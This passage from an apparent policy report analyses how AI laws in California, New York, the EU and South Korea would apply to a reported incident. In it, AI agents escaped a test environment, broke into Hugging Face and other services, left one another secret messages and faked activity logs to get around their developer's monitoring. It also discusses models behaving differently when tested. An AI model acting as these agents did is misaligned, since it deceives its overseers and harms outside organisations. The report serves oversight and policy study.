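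It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to get around OpenAI's monitoring. SB 53's exclusion for evaluations applies only to this clause and covers those designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking, and the secret messages had begun earlier, during training. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

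Cal OES has a better argument in the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Reasonable people could disagree about whether it did. The agents were trying to get test answers and showed no sign of trying to hurt anyone. But hundreds of them had worked together to break into a company that OpenAI had never told them to attack, and the same abilities could do much more damage if used against a hospital network or a power grid. SB 53 gave Cal OES no power to demand the logs that might have helped settle the question.

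A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That is a fair reading of the law and a sensible aim, because AI companies suffer phishing attacks and lose laptops like any other business, and reports about those would make the important ones harder to find. But in this case the developer's own model carried out the attack. Legislators could require developers to report attacks by their own models without including ordinary breaches.

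Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed that their models entered outside organisations' systems. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition. Companies have therefore mostly decided for themselves whom to tell and when. After an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal run by Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

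At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The definition is so narrow that a lack of reports to Cal OES would not show whether companies were obeying the law.

### The same facts in New York and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act would have had the same result if it had been in force, because it uses essentially the same definition. If the intrusion had qualified, New York would have required OpenAI to report it by about 23 July, counting from when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, and California would have required a report by 4 August. OpenAI went public before either date, so the shorter deadline would have made little difference.

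New York's "reasonable belief" test might have mattered more. An investigator could have asked whether the team that noticed the message board in May already knew enough for the reporting period to begin. The case would have been hard to win, because the team would have had to recognise a greatly increased catastrophic risk in what may have looked like a technical fault.

The Act requires a link to New York, which might also have been a problem. OpenAI never released the model most responsible, so the state would have needed evidence that some of the work on it took place in New York. The link would have been easier to show for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also played a role.

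New York could avoid California's problem without new legislation. From January 2027, DFS could use its rule-making power to require reports of escapes from test environments even if nobody is hurt.

South Korea's law was already in force in July, but MSIT would have learned of the intrusion only indirectly, if at all, from a later filing. If OpenAI's models met the criteria for frontier systems, the company had to monitor for safety incidents, respond to them and submit the results to the ministry. The Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects South Korea's market or users, so MSIT would also have needed to show such an effect. Without a death or similar serious harm, the grace period would probably have kept the ministry from opening an investigation.

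### A report to Brussels and a dispute about the law

OpenAI formally reported its intrusion into Hugging Face to the EU AI Office, but California's agency received no formal report, even though OpenAI is based in California and Hugging Face is also an American company. The AI Office later demanded more information. Tech Policy Press noted that the intrusion came shortly before the Commission gained its power to impose fines.

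It is still unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. Fischer and Presta point out that it caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and arguably no serious harm to property or breach of fundamental rights. Serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches under the Commission's guidelines, but these are not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be.

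OpenAI had signed the Code of Practice, which explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches, so it had less room to argue that it didn't have to report the incident. The Code's five-day reporting deadline would have expired around 25 July.

OpenAI did not file reports on two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift message board. In the other, in May, they targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers made the RubyGems incident public in September. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed it had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim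 that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

A report filed with the AI Office on that basis reflects the developer's own judgment of which incidents are serious. The Office also needs to hear about some less serious incidents, because an agent that misuses a website in May may be showing the same tendencies as one that breaks into a company in July.

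A more basic dispute is whether the AI Act applies to these events at all, since it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers read this exemption as covering OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, explains that this view rests on the Act being product legislation, built around placing something on the market or putting it into service. OpenAI did neither with the research model that led the attack. But Gori thinks experts have yet to agree on how far the AI Office can use its powers before a model is released.

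The Commission takes the opposite view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. This reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a provider that could ignore a model's dangers until release would assess loss of control only after the model had already had chances to escape.

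The exemption also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory to gather data. That definition fits a planned trial better than an escape, so the agents probably did not turn a laboratory test into a real-world one when they reached Hugging Face.

The Commission's strongest case may therefore be the one involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had already released the model, so the exemption for models not yet on the market should not apply, although OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with reduced safeguards. The case involving the unreleased research model is weaker. If a court accepted the lawyers' reading, a company could keep its most capable model for internal use and not have to report to the AI Office if it escaped. California's SB 53 clearly covers internal use, since a report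 must state whether the incident occurred during such use, but the law's definition of an incident is the obstacle to applying it here.

### What an emergency office can do with a report

If Cal OES had received a report in July, the report would have had to include only the date, a short, plain description, the reasons the event qualified, and whether it involved internal use. The Code of Practice calls for much more, including the chain of events, the harm and its victims, a root cause analysis, and the company's response.

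Cal OES must review the report and may send it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. It must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. If a model were attacking a water company or helping someone make a pathogen, the office could alert the people who run emergency services and coordinate the response. It does this work well, and an AI regulator could not easily replace it.

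It is less clear how Cal OES could help other companies protect themselves, because private companies are not on SB 53's list of permitted recipients. In an update to its first public statement on the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and said it was notifying the owners of affected services itself. Cal OES could presumably have issued a general warning or asked a federal cybersecurity agency to help, but it is unclear whether it could have passed the report to those companies.

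The office also cannot order a developer to stop a test. With a 15-day deadline, most of the reports it receives will describe events that are over, so they will be useful mainly for revealing patterns. From January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If no incident has met the threshold, the first report will contain little information about a year in which several leading developers lost control of agents. New York's first annual report is not due until 2028.

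Interpreting such patterns requires people who understand frontier models, and Cal OES has started to hire some. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026) while at the University of Oxford, has since joined the office. The report, which is about implementing SB 53, says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies how to triage that information as one of the choices that will shape the law for years.

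### Proposals to widen the duty

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. It was the first major AI company to request changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wants SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

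This would be an improvement because an incident would no longer have to injure someone to qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. But agents that took over a public website to exchange messages might not, because they may not have compromised anything confidential. Agents that seized control of the developer's own computers would not qualify unless they threatened a third party, though such a seizure may be the clearest early warning of a dangerous loss of control. Regulators in other fields ask for such warnings. American nuclear plants, for example, must report some safety-system failures within hours even if no radiation escapes.

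OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. Fischer and Presta still described SB 53's definition as narrow on 30 November, and it appears not to have been amended by early December.

When Mission Local asked about the law's limits, a spokesperson for Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the Department of Technology's annual review deals with which models and developers the law covers, not with what counts as a critical safety incident, so legislators would have to address that definition themselves.

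Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, says the state would have been better prepared under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion.

He is probably right. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The increase could come from a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or from a critical failure of the developer's controls. Both happened in July. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general, whose office could have investigated and sued. OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion did not demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, which the bill defined in terms of mass casualties, damage of at least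 $500 million and comparably grave threats. SB 53's deception clause leaves room for much the same argument, but SB 1047's definition fitted the facts better.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, claims that SB 1047's audits and other duties could have helped to stop incidents like this, which is a stronger claim than that a law would cover them. That depends on whether an auditor would have noticed the message board, which OpenAI's security team had cleared without understanding its significance.

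METR wants AI companies to log every case in which an agent clearly violates the intentions of its developer or user, however much harm it causes, and to have the most serious cases investigated in depth, The Decoder reports. METR had already documented dozens of such cases across the major AI companies. A legislature could require the log and let the enforcer inspect it, while reserving urgent reports for the worst events. Officials would not have to read about every minor failure as it happened, and a company could not hide an early warning by deciding that it was not serious.

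## Checking whether developers' safety claims are true

Incident reports, risk summaries and answers to information requests are a developer's own account of its models. To check that account, an enforcer has to test the model and examine its safeguards, or pay someone else to. The EU AI Office has the legal power to do this but had apparently not used it by early December 2026, and its safety team has fewer than 40 people. US state agencies have no such power under the frontier AI statutes, and California's cost estimates suggest very small teams.

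### What it takes to check a claim

Suppose a developer reports that its new model gives novices no useful help in making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards block almost every dangerous request. An evaluator would need a different version of the model to check each claim.

To check the claim about capability, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Companies usually have one for their own tests, often called a "helpful-only" model. Biologists can question it about the steps where novices normally fail and judge the answers. An uplift trial is slower and more expensive. Some volunteers get the model and others get only the internet, and the evaluators compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task. For hacking, testers build a network of computers and let the model try to break in.

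A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the test did not bring out its full ability. Testers can often raise the score by giving the model better software tools, more time or extra training on similar tasks. Extra training requires either the model's weights or a developer service that lets outsiders fine-tune it. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so evaluators want to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but companies often hide that reasoning from customers.

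To check the safeguards, the evaluator needs the version that customers use. Anyone with an account can start looking for ways around the safeguards, but the company may close the account of someone who keeps asking about pathogens. The work goes much faster if the company exempts evaluators from bans, explains how its filters work and shows which attempts the filters caught. OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute this kind of access to its ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and the institute submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

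Even thorough testing can miss rare behaviour. If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This estimate comes from dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would fail about 3,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is doubtful if the model can tell tests from real use.

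OpenAI's failure to notice its agents' message board depended on how it monitored its own systems, so testing a finished model would have revealed little about it. To check internal monitoring, evaluators need activity logs, interviews with security staff, and permission to stage misbehaviour and see whether anyone notices. This work suits security engineers better than biologists, and it requires people on site, as METR's investigation at OpenAI did.

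Someone then has to decide whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that developers choose for themselves what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. No rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. This would help an official see why two companies reached different conclusions from similar results, but the official would still need enough expertise to tell whether one of them had stopped testing too early.

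| Claim | Access an evaluator needs | Main skills |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | A version that does not refuse, its written reasoning, and ideally the weights | Biology, chemistry or hacking; machine-learning engineering |
| Safeguards prevent misuse | The customer version, protection from account bans, details of the filters | Adversarial testing |
| The company would notice a misbehaving agent | Activity logs, staff interviews, permission to stage incidents | Security engineering |
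| The overall risk is acceptable | The full risk assessment and the results behind it | Statistics and risk analysis, plus knowledge of the particular danger |

### The AI Office's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying, but only if the answers to formal information requests have left the Office unable to tell. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It can do this without suspecting a violation or first finding the provider's information insufficient, but only if the model is in the systemic-risk category.

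An evaluation would normally go through these steps:

1. The Office consults the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state. The Board gives an opinion and has no veto.
2. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. As Christoph notes, this comes before any request for access.
3. The Commission requests access. It must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and state the fines for refusing.
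4. The Office's own staff test the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do it. The experts can come from the Scientific Panel or from elsewhere.
5. If the results reveal a violation or a serious systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to act.

The Act mentions access through an API (the interface that lets other software use a model) and "further appropriate technical means", including source code. An evaluator could learn little about what a model can do from source code alone, because the model's abilities lie in its weights. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 makes an important addition by expressly covering the weights.

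A company would have good reason not to send its model weights to Brussels, because if they were stolen there, criminals or a hostile government could get hold of a dangerous model. Evaluators could avoid this problem by working on the company's own computers. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. These teams could watch a model during development and examine the lab's internal monitoring, which is hard to do well in a one-off test. But most of the labs are in the United States, so a permanent EU inspectorate there would need a lot of cooperation from the companies and probably from the US government.

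The dispute over whether the AI Act covers unreleased models also affects evaluations. If a court decided that the Act doesn't cover them, the Office could have no right to inspect a more capable model that a company uses internally, even if it had the right to inspect everything about the company's released model.

### The Scientific Panel and hired evaluators

Uuk reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the Scientific Panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Besides raising alerts, the panel's members help the AI Office develop evaluation tools and methods, and advise it on which models belong in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can also appoint them to carry out an evaluation.

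A Panel alert is probably the quickest legal route from an outside expert's concern to a test of the model, because the Office can go straight to an evaluation without first exhausting its information requests. However, Panel membership does not give experts access to any model, so they have to base an alert on public information, their own research or documents that the Commission obtains for them. An alert is therefore more likely after an incident has become public than before, and most likely for a model that outsiders can already use.

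The experts also have other jobs. They can spot a badly designed test or spend a few weeks on an evaluation, but they can't run a laboratory for the Office in their spare time. In 2024 the Commission included a lead scientific adviser in the Office's structure to keep its model evaluations scientifically sound, but one adviser can't run a laboratory either.

Most of the hands-on work will therefore fall to the safety team and to contractors. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance with AI safety. It divided the work by type of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and added a separate contract for software to test AI agents. Contractors can build tests before a case arises, which is useful because a good biology test can take months to design, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

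The Commission may struggle to find contractors who have not worked with the developers, because until recently hardly anyone else had models worth testing or the money to pay for the tests.

### No sign of a compulsory evaluation

The Commission does not appear to have compelled any developer to submit a model for evaluation. Euractiv reported that it first used its new powers in August, to send information requests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could evaluate models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him as adding that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore".

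According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain were still urging EU leaders in November to follow up those requests, starting with evaluations. In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A confidential evaluation could already have been under way, but it would be odd for well-connected specialists to campaign for one if it were.

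The law partly explains the delay. Constantin reported that the AI Office had already judged the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient, but Article 92 refers to information that the Office gathers through formal requests. The Office therefore has to find the formal replies insufficient too before it can evaluate compliance. It could have avoided that step by investigating systemic risk instead. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company seems a strong enough reason to do that, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

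Waiting also makes incidents harder to investigate. An evaluation in December can test whichever version of a model still exists, but it can't recreate the conditions of July unless the company has kept the original model, its tools and its logs. The Office would do well to demand that companies preserve these as soon as it learns of an incident, as 15 American attorneys general did in their letter to OpenAI.

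South Korea's science ministry has deferred most investigations, and no US state agency can order an evaluation under the three frontier statutes. So probably no government has carried out a compulsory evaluation of a frontier model under any of the five laws.

### How many people the AI Office has

A Commission official told Tech Policy Press in July 2026 that the AI Office had 145 staff across six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The rest do other work, such as supporting AI research and industry, so the total is a poor measure of the Office's capacity to check a model.

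Other counts from the same summer differ but are compatible. Agence Europe reported in June that 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety, which is close enough that rounding or a few job changes could explain the gap. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research group, said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement. Each team is about that size, so she may have counted only one. Lawyers in the compliance team do enforcement work when they write an information request, but they can't run a hacking test.

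Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, recommends that the AI Office have 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office's safety and compliance teams together have 72 people, or 45% of that number. This percentage overstates current staffing for general-purpose models, because the compliance team also deals with other parts of the AI Act. The Office's total of 145 staff is not comparable with the recommended 160, who would supervise only general-purpose models.

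The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office, the same number as the safety team has now. If all of them went to the two teams, the total would reach 110, still 50 short. Some will probably go elsewhere, because the Commission says the posts are for the Office's "new enforcement tasks", and since August those tasks have included supervising many chatbots and the AI features of large online platforms. The posts also depend on the 2027 EU budget.

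| Group | People | Per company, for eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team, July 2026 | 38 | 4.8 |
| Safety and compliance teams, July 2026 | 72 | 9 |
| Both teams plus all 38 proposed posts | 110 | 13.8 |
| Pour Demain's minimum for 2030 | 160 | 20 |

The eight companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. The list leaves out Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models Europeans also use. Fewer than five safety specialists per company would have to cover biology, chemistry, hacking, loss of control and manipulation, and a company may release several models a year. Some of these specialists must also write guidance, manage contractors and read reports.

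Touzet proposes concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. If the safety team worked only on Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it would have almost 13 people for each, enough for a serious evaluation of one model at a time. She suggests starting with cyber risks, but warns against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they have produced no visible "warning shot". The obvious danger is that a less closely watched company, perhaps one with weaker safeguards, catches up.

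The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of around £66 million a year, and it has tested models from several leading developers before release. But it is a research body with no power to demand access, so a company can turn it away or limit what it sees. The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access but lacks the institute's testing capacity. An enforcer with both could check most of the claims that frontier developers make.

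The EU should be able to pay for 160 staff, the number given by Pour Demain, but finding them will be harder. If each employee cost €150,000 a year including overheads, which is a rough assumption, the total would be €24 million a year. That is about a third of the UK institute's budget, although the EU would also have to pay for computing and contractors.

### Staff in South Korea and the EU member states

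South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff, slightly fewer than the AI Office's safety team, though South Korea has a far smaller population than the EU. The institute can develop tests and advise the science ministry (MSIT), but only the ministry has enforcement powers. The two could work well together if the ministry's power to investigate facts turns out to cover testing models. If it doesn't, the institute will depend on companies' voluntary cooperation, as its British counterpart does.

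National market-surveillance authorities in the EU need different staff because they check AI systems. A medical-device regulator needs people who understand clinical software, and a labour inspectorate needs people who can recognise a biased hiring tool. The AI Act requires each member state to give its authorities enough staff with a thorough understanding of AI, and to report to the Commission every two years on the authorities' staff and funding. An authority can also call on the Scientific Panel's experts, though it may have to pay a fee. This is a sensible option for a small country that might need a frontier specialist twice a year.

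### Staff in California and New York

Cal OES and the California Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, are much bigger than the AI Office. The governor's budget for 2026–27 included 1,914 positions for Cal OES and 6,093 for the Department of Justice, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). Almost all staff at the two agencies do other work, such as managing disaster grants, running emergency communications and prosecuting crimes.

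While legislators were considering SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimated that Cal OES's continuing costs could be in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many people it needed.

The California Legislature recorded that Cal OES expected to need six full-time posts for SB 833, a separate bill on human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, at $4.6 million in the first year and $2.6 million a year afterwards. After the first year, that is about $430,000 a post, including training and security software. At that rate, $2 million to $3 million a year would pay for five to seven people under SB 53. That would be a reasonable number for receiving reports, but far too few to test models from several companies, even if the law allowed such testing.

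The California attorney general's office expected that hiring staff to enforce SB 53 would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, which could pay for as few as one or two people. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's AI laws. Even a few such hires could matter, because a lawyer who doesn't know that a helpful-only model exists won't think to subpoena the results of testing it. But California has passed many AI laws, on subjects from chatbots to deepfakes, and the same few technologists will have to help with all of them.

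New York's DFS office, which starts work under the RAISE Act in January, may be able to afford specialists more easily than Cal OES because large developers will pay for its administration. If it hires only financial examiners and lawyers, its annual report will mostly repeat what developers tell it.

### Can anyone verify compliance with SB 53?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard because it provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, which ARI expects to catch only fairly egregious cases. ARI cites the expert report that Newsom commissioned before SB 53, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient". The report gave the example of tobacco companies, which misled the public about evidence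 that already existed.

An earlier text of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, and the attorney general would have included summaries of the auditors' reports in an annual report to the legislature and governor, according to the California Legislature. Without the audits, the state has no regular source of information about a company's compliance other than the company and its employees.

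*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, is more favourable. They describe SB 53 as a way for governments to avoid both acting too early, which may lock in bad rules, and waiting, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence about how those practices work. Governments can then use the evidence to write better laws. In their account, public bodies also have the power to verify what the companies say.

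Publication lets outsiders verify some of a developer's claims. Developers must state in their transparency reports whether outsiders helped with the risk assessments, so researchers, journalists and customers can see which companies let someone else check their work. Anyone can compare a company's framework with what the company later does. Researchers can also try to break a released model's safeguards and compare their results with the company's claims. Nothing in SB 53 stops the attorney general's technologists from running the same tests through an ordinary account. If the company has published the model's weights, researchers can remove the safeguards and measure the model's capabilities.

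Outside scrutiny works much less well for the claims that matter most to catastrophic risk. Outsiders can't access a model that a company uses only internally, inspect the company's monitoring, or see what a closed model would do without its safeguards. For example, public scrutiny of OpenAI's framework would not have revealed its agents' message board.

ARI is right about how SB 53 currently handles verification. The law largely fails to provide the powers that *Trust but Verify* describes, and Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California "will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They and ARI disagree more about whether a law with this gap is a good start, which depends partly on how easily legislators can improve it. California's legislature can amend SB 53 every year, whereas ARI was worried that Congress would adopt the same text and then leave it unchanged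 for a decade.

ARI also objects that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, a problem that verification would not solve. A company could publish a framework saying that it does "essentially nothing" about a risk because it considers the risk unimportant.

### California's turn towards outside verification

California has started to fill the gap with two bills on private auditors, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

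Neither law requires frontier developers to hire outside reviewers. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* describes the SB 813 scheme as voluntary. AB 1405 applies to people who audit compliance with state law, and it bars unregistered auditors from doing so once the registry opens. The registry must open by 1 January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create a separate auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

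Nine days later Newsom tried to speed things up. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, and appears to bring the registry forward to December 2027. Newsom also told the agency to study whether the state should require large frontier developers to:

- host verification organisations in their labs for regular audits and evaluations;
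- have their frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified.

The agency responded on 18 November by recommending that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would address both of ARI's objections, because auditors could test against a standard that the company did not write. It would also cover unreleased models, which the AI Office may or may not be able to evaluate.

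These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. Legislators gave up on compulsory audits in 2025, but that was before the summer's break-ins.

A statute can require an evaluation without specifying the tests, and let an agency or a verification organisation keep the methods current, which is roughly how financial auditing works. This flexibility matters because a test that challenged the best models in January may be too easy by December. It also addresses the objection in Albergotti (2026), *US needs nimble approach to technological governance*, that laws like SB 813 become outdated almost immediately. Albergotti adds that oversight of AI may be impossible or too expensive,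 but the expense is small beside what leading developers spend on training.

### Pay, hiring and borrowed expertise

All these plans depend on a small group of researchers. Leading AI companies can pay an experienced researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year, plus shares. The European Commission has fixed pay scales and hires many specialists on contracts of up to six years. Its staff normally have to be EU citizens, which excludes most of the British and American researchers who have done this kind of work. If the 38 new posts remain in the final budget, the Office will probably spend much of 2027 filling them.

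The UK institute shows that a government can compete for evaluators without matching company salaries. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, well above normal civil-service pay, and could offer early access to unreleased models. The AI Office could offer something similar if it used its Article 92 power to evaluate models. A job reading companies' documents will attract fewer good evaluators, because they want to evaluate models.

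An enforcer can also get expertise from outside. For US states, the obvious choice is CAISI, the federal AI standards centre. Its predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In 2025 CAISI's testers found an attack that took control of a user's ChatGPT Agent session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Cal OES may send incident reports to the federal government, so it could ask CAISI to help interpret them.

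CAISI is unlikely to test models for the states. Developers have given it access voluntarily, and they would probably give less if it passed its findings to a state attorney general who might sue them. The Trump administration also opposes state AI laws, so it has little reason to help enforce them.

Private evaluators are a more realistic option for the states. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California may require continuous testing. The AI Office also needs contractors. They will all need the same scarce specialists, and if demand grows faster than supply, audit firms may send junior staff with checklists. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on common tests, so that several enforcers could use one thorough evaluation. Christoph notes that the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea already belong to an international network that develops shared evaluation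 methods.

Sharing the results would be harder than sharing the methods. The AI Office has to protect the trade secrets it learns during an evaluation, and a full account of how testers defeated a safeguard could help someone misuse the model. The AI Office could give its findings to Cal OES or DFS if the developer consented. Without that consent or a formal agreement between the governments, a state could read a company's reassuring summary without knowing that the AI Office had test results that contradicted it.

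## Ordering changes and imposing penalties

An enforcer that finds a serious problem can ask the developer to fix it, order a fix, or impose a fine. The European Commission and South Korea's science ministry (MSIT) can issue orders themselves, but the attorneys general of California and New York have to persuade a judge to issue them. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine is almost 30,000 times South Korea's.

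### From dialogue to fines in the EU

The AI Office's preferred first tool for assessing compliance is "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's summary of its guidance. The Office expected these dialogues to continue, perhaps more intensively, after August 2026. If a dialogue doesn't resolve its concerns, the Office can use its formal powers.

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to:

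- comply with the duties that apply to general-purpose models of every kind, for example by completing missing technical documentation;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about one;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Only the power to demand risk reduction expressly depends on an evaluation. In principle, the Commission could therefore withdraw a model it had never tested, if doing so was necessary and appropriate. It would struggle to defend such a drastic step in court using only the developer's documents, so it will probably want test results first.

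A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the case. This suits a company that wants no formal finding against it, and safeguards may be in place months earlier than after a contested decision. But the Commission needs technical staff to judge whether the promised safeguards would work, or it could close a case in exchange for inadequate ones.

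The Commission can fine a provider for breaching its duties, mishandling an information request, refusing access to a model or disobeying an order under Article 93. The maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. It then sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

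The provider can challenge the decision in the EU courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An order to withdraw a model stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it. The provider has to request the suspension and show why the matter is urgent.

Enforcement could take a long time. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. An AI case could move faster if the facts were simpler, but American trade pressure could slow it down.

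Fining OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion would also be difficult because the intrusion came shortly before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, and penalties generally cannot apply retroactively. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining OpenAI over a failure that continued into August or a misleading answer to a later information request.

### South Korea's orders and small fines

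MSIT can order a company to suspend a service or correct a violation without a court's permission, so it can stop a dangerous service in fewer legal steps than any American state can.

The fines are much weaker. The law firm Cooley puts the maximum at 30 million won, or about $21,000. It says companies can be fined for failing to tell users about the use of AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative, disobeying a corrective order, or refusing a government inspection.

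That list does not include failing to manage a frontier model's risks. If a developer ignored its safety duties, MSIT would first have to order it to comply, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. Once the grace period ends, MSIT could fine a company for failing to label its chatbot as AI without issuing an order first.

An order may still work without a large fine behind it, because a company that has Korean customers or hopes to sell to the Korean government has good reasons not to defy a ministry in public. Those reasons are weakest for a foreign developer with little business in the country. Such a developer might also fall below the thresholds that require a representative in Korea, in which case MSIT would have nobody there to deal with.

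### Lawsuits in California and New York

SB 53 has a very short penalty section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or send a required document, or produces one that does not comply;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
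- fails to follow its own frontier AI framework.

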